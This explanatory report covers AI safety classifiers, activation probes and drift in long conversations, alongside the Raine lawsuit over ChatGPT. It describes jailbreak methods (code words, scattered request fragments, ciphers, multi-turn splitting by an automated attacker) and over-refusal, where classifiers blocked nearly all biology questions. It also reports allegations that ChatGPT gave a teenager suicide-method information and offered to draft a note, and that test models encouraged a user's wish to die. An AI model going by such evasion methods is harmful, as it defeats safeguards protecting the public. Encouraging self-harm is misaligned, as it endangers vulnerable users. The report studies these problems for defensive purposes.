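The prototype refused too many harmless questions for everyday use. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic reports that it was not statistically significant.

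In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included using ciphers and replacing the name of a chemical with an ordinary word.

### Answers in code words

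Each classifier read only the question or only the answer, and attackers learned to exploit that. Suppose a user who wants help breaking into a bank has the model call the vault a greenhouse and the alarm a sprinkler. The model then advises turning off the sprinkler before opening the greenhouse. By itself this is gardening advice, so a classifier that reads only the answer has no basis for blocking it.

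Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that set up this sort of code. But an attacker could scatter pieces of the request through a long, otherwise ordinary text and have the model put them together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found both weaknesses when they tested the 2025 design further.

Such tricks also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. A person who can't check the chemistry would take a considerable risk by relying on answers of that quality. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers may find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

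### One classifier for the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the user's input first, then judges the answer again after each batch of tokens Claude writes, with the rest of the conversation as context. In the bank example, the request shows what the greenhouse is. A request scattered through a long text also becomes easier to detect once the model starts assembling the pieces in its answer.

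The researchers didn't need to train the classifier specially for this, because an ordinary input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The system stored its earlier computations so it didn't have to reprocess the conversation for every batch. The checks still took 50% more compute than before, because a larger model now read the answers.

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers built a cascade of two classifiers. The first reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a better classifier that uses about three times as much compute. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used.

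A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, because the second stage can still let the answer through, but the second stage can't correct a miss. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

The first stage still accounted for most of the cost, and Cunningham and colleagues found something far cheaper to put there. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These contain information about the text so far, and the model has to compute them anyway. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the token at position *t*, with activations *a*(*t*), the score is

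*z*(*t*) = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probe converts the score to an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*(*t*))

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a score of −2 to about 12%.

The score for one token can jump for no good reason, and a single jump would be enough to stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the score over a window of 16 tokens:

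*z̄*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The high score alone would give a probability of 99.97%, but the average of all 16 scores is −1.4, which gives about 20%. Several high scores in a row would still trigger the classifier. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

Another difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might open with the same chemistry lesson, but only one then turns to weapons, so that one is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". A training method that counted every position equally would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the lesson, although nothing in the lesson is dangerous.

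Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by the probe's own score. The quantity that training tries to minimise, called the loss, is

loss = Σ *v*(*t*) × error(*t*), with *v*(*t*) = e^(*z̄*(*t*)/τ) / Σ e^(*z̄*(*s*)/τ)

The second sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. If *p̄*(*t*) is the probability calculated from the averaged score, the error is −ln *p̄*(*t*) for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − *p̄*(*t*)) for a harmless one. The setting τ determines how much of the weight goes to the highest scores, and the researchers used τ = 1.

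For example, if an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, the weights are 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. If the exchange is harmful, rating the opening as safe adds almost no penalty. If it is harmless, nearly all the penalty comes from the false alarm at the end. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm stops the rest of the answer.

In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the system stores only one number. The average resembles the running score that some detectors keep for a conversation, but because it is an average, a steady low score never adds up to an alarm.

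The calculation takes very little compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe was also accurate, missing roughly 1.4% of the attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests with human attackers. It did better than the cascade's first classifier and almost as well as the second, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, got similar results with a slightly more complex probe on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe had 12.6 million parameters and recognised harmful text about as well as guard models with 7 or 8 billion. They did not test it against deliberate evasion.

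In Anthropic's final system, the probe scores everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The probe and classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that together they add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activity harder to manipulate than its text. This is plausible for attackers who can only send messages, but the human attackers faced the probe and classifier together, so their results don't test the probe alone.

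### Thirteen successes, then two, five and one

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table gives their results, with 95% intervals calculated on the assumption that successes occur independently and at a constant rate:

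| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand (95% interval) | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

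Anthropic concludes that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. The best estimate supports this, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. The interval for the exchange classifier runs from 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand, and the old rate of 0.019 is well within it. If the two designs were equally secure, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance.

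The intervals for the cascade and the final system also include the old rate. Combining the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence of an improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more secure than the 2025 design, a gap this large in their favour would appear by chance a little under 5% of the time. There is also good reason to expect an improvement, because the new classifiers receive information that the old ones lacked. The newer systems are probably more secure, but how much more is uncertain.

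The systems tested also protected three different Claude models. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. These changes may have made the attackers more effective. If so, the figures understate how well the newer systems work.

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find and failed on at least one of the eight questions. Paid testers had also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside that programme later found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The absence of a universal jailbreak in such a programme is therefore little evidence of what a more determined group could do.

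Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals makes the improvement in false alarms look larger than it is. The figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the later paper also reports a rate of 0.073% on real traffic for its own version of the old design. Compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refused slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the cascade had. The saving in computation is much larger and clearer.

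### What carries over to hidden instructions and drift

In all these tests, a user was trying to get forbidden information about weapons. If a planted document made Claude write the same information, an exchange classifier could stop the answer regardless of where the request came from. But most hidden instructions are written to produce something else, such as the supplier's new account number in the email summary, which no list of forbidden content would include.

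The probes may help in a case like Gemini's, where the model encrypted its weapons instructions before they reached the output filter. A probe runs while the model is generating, so it could detect the plain text as the model passes it to the encryption program, if it also covers tool calls.

Anthropic uses separate safeguards against hidden instructions in general. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, reports tests on Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. In a browser, 29.7% of planted instructions worked without safeguards, 6.5% with the existing ones, and none with an updated set. The existing safeguards had worked better on Claude Opus 4.8, where they cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but evidently a safeguard that works on one model may need rebuilding for the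 next.

More of the design applies to drift, since the exchange classifier reads the conversation and its training data includes attacks over several turns. For Fable 5, Anthropic built a similar probe and classifier to stop cyberattacks, and trained them mostly on long tasks. It then had an automated attacker try to complete simple hacking tasks in up to 400 turns. The attacker split the tasks into smaller pieces and went back whenever the system blocked a request. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, which had weaker safeguards.

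Outside testers had mixed results. The company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get a guarded model to produce ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared, not just to risky words. The UK AI Security Institute found a way within a few hours to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one.

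The check may also act late. In a standard test that asks a model to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The first steps of such work probably look much like ordinary programming.

All this applies to subjects that the rules cover. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 58% of cases with its classifiers on, and Mythos 5 in 54% without them. For child safety the figures were 88% and 89%. Both differences are well within the margins of error, so the classifiers had no measurable effect. They weren't built for these subjects, and they wouldn't have stopped the letter to the neighbour either.

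An exchange classifier, like the detectors that score a conversation, can't connect requests made in separate conversations. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, but it can investigate stored conversations only after the user has received the answers.

### What the safeguards cost users of Fable 5

Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model when it came out on 9 June 2026. Its safeguards covered most of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, a much broader range than the weapons classifiers covered. When the safeguards flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user received a notice. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal by default.

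A weaker answer is usually better than none, but the safeguards raised many false alarms. Anthropic reported at launch that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal. The final system for weapons queries had refused 0.05% of queries. The figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries, but most of the difference probably comes from the breadth of the rules and the cautious thresholds.

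The average also hides large differences between users. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collected reports from independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it took over on about 35%, sometimes partway through a task. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

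Vals AI also ran GPQA Diamond, a science exam. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have stopped at least 37% of the questions. Someone using Fable 5 to write a novel might never notice the safeguards, but a biologist who paid for the model hardly ever got an answer.

One set of safeguards, aimed at people using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models, was initially hidden from users. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Users objected, and within days the company made these safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and warned that users might now get more false alarms.

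In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 again answered most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less. The later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic reports that its cybersecurity safeguards still act more often than those of Opus 5.

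### The disputed bypass

Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

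Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the method worked but disputes that it was dangerous. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It describes the work as routine defence. As a precaution, the safeguards deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but too close to dangerous ones, and the Amazon method got past them only for requests in that margin.

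The classifier let through something it was supposed to block, so it failed by its own rules. But if anyone could get the same code from older models, the failure gave attackers little or nothing new. The comparison with other models comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. A US government testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

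The repair, a new classifier, blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. False alarms from such repairs can accumulate, because each repair makes the safeguards stricter for everybody to stop something that few people were trying to do.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under their draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this might have helped the government judge the Amazon report before anyone lost access.

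A well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, made a weaker claim, announcing soon after the launch that Fable 5 was "liberated" and publishing screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It added that persuading a model to stop refusing doesn't switch off classifiers that run separately from it.

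### What a proof rules out

No classifier in these tests was perfect, and for some rules no classifier can be. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), published in November, proves this. The proof depends on whether a rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any text and always finish with the right answer on whether the rule forbids it. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is undecidable because no algorithm can identify all such programs without error.

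The theorem applies to a model that could produce any finite text. For such a model, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the rule is decidable. If an algorithm decides the rule, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, someone can classify any text by searching through all possible prompts and random choices until a combination makes the model produce that text, then running the guard on it. The search always ends because the model can produce any text, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the rule.

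The file-deleting rule is undecidable because, as Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program doesn't itself delete files, and we add an instruction to delete a file after it finishes. The new program deletes the file only if the original one stops. A perfect guard against file-deleting programs would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

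For an undecidable rule, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them and correct the guard for each one, which would make it perfect, and no perfect guard exists for an undecidable rule. So a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. This limit applies to every algorithm, including a better language model used as the guard.

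Amer and colleagues make clear that the theorem's assumptions limit where it applies. Real systems limit the length of an answer, so there are finitely many possible answers, and a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as a table of verdicts too long to build. The theorem also requires a precisely defined rule. Nobody has defined "helps to make a weapon" as an exact set of texts, so the proof doesn't directly apply to Anthropic's classifiers. The ways around the classifiers exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as missing context, which better engineering can reduce.

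Some checks on a program's actions can be perfect even where a check on its text can't. A monitor doesn't have to predict whether a program will delete a file if it can block the attempt. This works for any specified action, as long as the monitor receives every action and can block it. That condition is difficult to meet in practice because agents often have routes around their controls, as Toyoda and colleagues found.

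The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for a guard. In ordinary use, a finite but possibly enormous set of texts accounts for nearly all of what a model produces. A guard that classified those texts correctly and blocked everything else would almost never make a mistake that a user noticed, although it would still be wrong about infinitely many texts that nobody asks for.

Attackers look for exactly the texts that a guard gets wrong, so a low average error doesn't protect against them. Suppose that a share α of all uses comes from attackers, that each attacker gets a forbidden answer past the guard with probability σ, and that each success does damage of at least λ. Then

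expected damage per use ≥ α × σ × λ

however rarely the guard is wrong about ordinary text. A guard can still be worth having if it makes σ smaller. On Anthropic's generated attacks, the 2025 classifiers reduced σ from 86% to 4.4%. If the same attackers did the same damage with each success, that would prevent about 95% of the harm, though attackers who adapt would do better. Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who writes a rule for a guardrail state the error rate they will accept, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker.

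## ChatGPT in long conversations with people in distress

Attackers search for harmful answers that a guardrail lets through, but other people can receive such answers without looking for them. A long conversation about someone's own despair can drift as the letter to the neighbour did, and the user may then be the person harmed.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The family's lawyers, Jay Edelson and colleagues, later filed the *First Amended Complaint*.

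According to the family, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was confiding in it about his anxiety, and then his suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that in the following months ChatGPT, running on the GPT-4o model, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have found, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that by March 2025 he was using it for nearly four hours a day.

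OpenAI replied in court on 25 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam towards help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. He had also told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of the product had caused or contributed to any harm, and that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). Edelson called the filing disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in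 the way it was programmed to act.

Both sides accept that Adam talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but they disagree about how to characterize the conversations as a whole and whether they led to his death. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December 2026 that families were still fighting such cases in San Francisco, so the allegations about ChatGPT's role remain unproven.

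Some of the competing figures from Adam's family and OpenAI are compatible. The family counts 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide and 213 times that Adam did. Some of ChatGPT's mentions were presumably in the referrals to help that OpenAI counts. Even a hundred referrals to a helpline would not rule out a dangerous answer at another time.

### What happened to the flags

The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation classifier scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It gave 181 of them a score above 50% and 23 a score above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam despite these flags.

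The lawyers say these scores came from OpenAI's own monitoring at the time. OpenAI also offers a moderation classifier to outside developers, so someone with copies of the messages could have produced similar scores later. Those later scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI had on record while Adam was alive.

If OpenAI did have the scores, the main failure came after detection. A detector can notice 23 messages with scores above 90% without remembering the whole conversation. For a flag to protect someone, a person with the authority to act has to receive it and respond in time. Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT took place before dawn, a few hours before his mother found him. A reviewer who started work at nine would have been too late to respond to that exchange, but could have acted on the flags from the months before.

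OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the family sued, describes what the company did with flagged conversations. If its systems detected a user planning to hurt other people, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Classifiers also checked ChatGPT's answers, and the system blocked those they found went against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. OpenAI acknowledged that the system had failed to block some answers it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious they were.

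That explanation fits well with the family's allegation that the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm. The messages before it made its meaning plain, but a classifier given only the picture can't use them. The explanation fits the 23 high scores less well, since the classifier evidently did not underestimate the risk in those cases.

However, a high self-harm score may indicate that an answer needs care without showing whether the answer was harmful. A message in which someone writes that they want to die should get a high score, and a good answer to it will probably mention suicide too. The total of 377 doesn't separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's, so it can't show how many answers an output guardrail should have blocked.

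A detector that tracks the share of messages flagged can also miss an increase that a weekly count would show. The family alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a chat here means one message, two or three flags a week at thirty messages a day would be about 1% of the total, and so would more than twenty a week in April. The share might therefore have stayed the same while the weekly count rose about tenfold.

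### Safeguards that weaken in long exchanges

OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages respond in a way it was trained to avoid. This drift happens without an attacker, unlike the drift in a multi-turn attack such as Crescendo.

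The family's lawyers treat the statement as an admission that OpenAI knew of a dangerous flaw. They also point to OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, the model scored 100% on single prompts but only 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The later, multi-turn test may also have contained harder questions. Still, Anthropic reported a similar kind of gap for Claude Fable 5.1, which did far worse in whole conversations about self-harm than on single requests.

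As with Crescendo, a separate guardrail that reads only the latest exchange could catch an openly dangerous answer but would miss one that is dangerous only because of something the user wrote an hour earlier.

OpenAI's first changes concerned which model answers and who is notified of an alarm. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI planned to use ChatGPT's existing router, a program that chooses between fast models and reasoning models, to make the switch when the system detected signs of acute distress.

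Routing is a form of input screening, since it acts before there is an answer to check. A false alarm does little harm because the user still gets an answer, perhaps a slower one. But routing works only if the router detects the distress and the second model responds well to the same long conversation, including any poor answers the first model gave.

OpenAI also introduced parental controls that September. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive a notification when the system detects acute distress. OpenAI later extended the idea to adults, who can name a "Trusted Contact" to be notified. Both features work only for people who have set them up.

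Later that year OpenAI updated the model. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common across several areas of mental health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of suicide-related answers that met the guidelines rose from 77% to 91%, and OpenAI put the model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. Although external experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers, these are OpenAI's measurements against its own guidelines, and about one in eleven suicide-related answers still fell short.

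### Notes carried between conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes two further changes. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to interpret a request using earlier messages, because an ordinary question can mean something different after signs of despair or anger. ChatGPT should then refuse the dangerous part, try to calm the situation, or guide the person towards support.

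The second change deals with people who start a new conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a safety summary, a short factual note about something from an earlier conversation that could matter in a serious situation. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create the notes and how long the model should use them.

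Suppose the man with the noisy neighbour tells ChatGPT on Monday how he has been recording when she comes and goes. On Wednesday, he starts a new conversation and asks what time a certain evening class finishes. Even a guardrail that read the whole of the second conversation would find only one harmless question. A note saved from Monday would give ChatGPT a reason to be careful with the answer.

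OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and to be difficult. It reported these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe answer:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the gains are relative. Suppose the model had answered safely in 40% of the long conversations about self-harm. A relative gain of 50% would raise that to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%. If OpenAI meant that unsafe answers had fallen by half, the rate of safe answers would be 70%.

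ChatGPT failed in at least a third of these test conversations before the update, whether the 50% gain was relative or in percentage points. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 50% requires a starting rate of 67% or less, and a gain of 50 points requires 50% or less. The tests were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use was surely much lower. But OpenAI evidently still had a lot to fix in May 2026, nine months after it wrote about the problem. OpenAI ran the tests internally, and no outside group has replicated them.

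OpenAI also had the summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because an average of 4.34 could include some summaries that were badly wrong. If a summary wrongly records that someone has talked of suicide, ChatGPT may treat a later question about medicine doses as a warning sign, and the user won't know why. OpenAI found that users in ordinary conversations had no meaningful preference between answers written with the summaries and answers written without them.

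The training and the notes both inform the model that writes the answer. Neither is an output guardrail, because nothing separate from that model has to approve the result. Better information can help the model write a good answer, whereas a guardrail could only block a bad one. But the same model has to both detect the danger and respond well to it. If a long conversation has made the model less reliable, it may misinterpret the notes too. An output guardrail could receive the same notes and check the answer independently, but this would expose sensitive information to one more system.

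### Measuring drift inside a model

OpenAI's tests judge drift by the answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its average activations for each. They also recorded the activations when it answered as itself. Subtracting the average for the characters from the average for the normal assistant gives a direction, *v*, which they call the Assistant Axis:

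*v* = mean(assistant) − mean(characters)

The dot product *h* · *v* measures how far the model's activations *h* lie along the direction *v*. A high value means the model is close to its usual character. The calculation resembles the linear probes in Anthropic's classifiers, but it measures the model's character rather than whether the text is harmful.

The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user, and none of the users attempted a jailbreak.

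The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, although drift is usually pictured as something that builds up. The wording of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a criminal character, then moved back towards normal as the user asked for practical explanations. It refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A change of subject can therefore undo much of the movement. But someone in distress has little reason to change the subject, and each new message partly responds to what the model wrote before.

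Moving away from the usual character doesn't always cause harm. In a separate experiment, the researchers combined 2,750 different openings with 440 harmful requests. The model's position on the assistant axis after the opening correlated moderately with its rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant's end of the axis. A model playing an angel was about as far from its usual character as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A guardrail that flagged every departure from the usual character would catch much of the harm, but it would also flag a lot of harmless fiction.

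Lu and colleagues didn't build an alarm. They limited the movement directly, with a method they call activation capping. If *v* has length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed, the method changes the activations as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 2. If the model's position is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If its position is −1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and brings the position back to 2. The formula changes the activations only along this direction. The researchers had to apply it in several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded, which was close to the average for normal answers.

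Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined performance on four tests of other abilities, including one of emotional intelligence. However, the 60% figure comes from 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Without capping, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

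The evidence on people in distress comes from individual conversations with simulated users. In one, Llama's tone grew more attached as the user withdrew from other people, and it eventually encouraged the user's wish to die. In another, Qwen promised lasting companionship to a user who was cutting off all human contact. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on, Llama identified the signs of serious distress, and Qwen gently suggested talking to other people. These examples show that capping can work, but not how often it does. A real user would also have written different messages in reply to the changed answers.

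All three models are small by current standards and none reasoned before answering, so the axis may behave differently in models like those behind ChatGPT. Capping changes the model while it is writing, so it isn't a guardrail, but a guardrail could use the same measurement. It could track the model's position on the axis during a conversation and send an answer for a closer check when the model moves too far.

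### The cost of stepping in

A system that responds to distress will often respond to people who don't need it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If only a tiny share of them are in acute danger, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones, as can a detector for rare attacks.

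How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. A student who asks for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* may not notice if the system switches to a slower model, but a notification to the student's parents may frighten them. It makes sense to use the mildest responses at low thresholds and to contact other people only when the evidence is stronger.

Alerts can also discourage people in distress from talking to ChatGPT. A teenager who expects it to tell a parent may stop confiding in it, or move to a chatbot with no safeguards. An adult may not want a company to store notes about a bad week, even for a short time. OpenAI lets adults choose a contact, which avoids some of these problems, but the most isolated people may have nobody to name.

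Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes two of the main allegations, that OpenAI falsely presented harmful products as safe and that it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. Closer monitoring of conversations might address the first complaint, but it would involve handling more of the sensitive data at issue in the second.

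Refusing to talk is the simplest response, and the Raine family regards it as the safer one. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They attribute the change to a desire to keep people using the product. OpenAI says it aims to be helpful and denies trying to hold people's attention. A flat refusal also has a drawback, because someone who writes to a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else awake to talk to and could take the refusal as one more rejection.

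An output guardrail offers a middle course between stopping the conversation and continuing it as before. It can replace information about methods in an answer with the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK, while the assistant keeps talking and encourages the person to contact somebody. The guardrail has to block specific content, because blocking every answer about suicide would also remove the supportive ones. It would still miss an answer that doesn't mention methods but subtly encourages someone to withdraw from their family. OpenAI's published results don't show which approach is best, because they include grades for the answers but not what happened to the people who received them.
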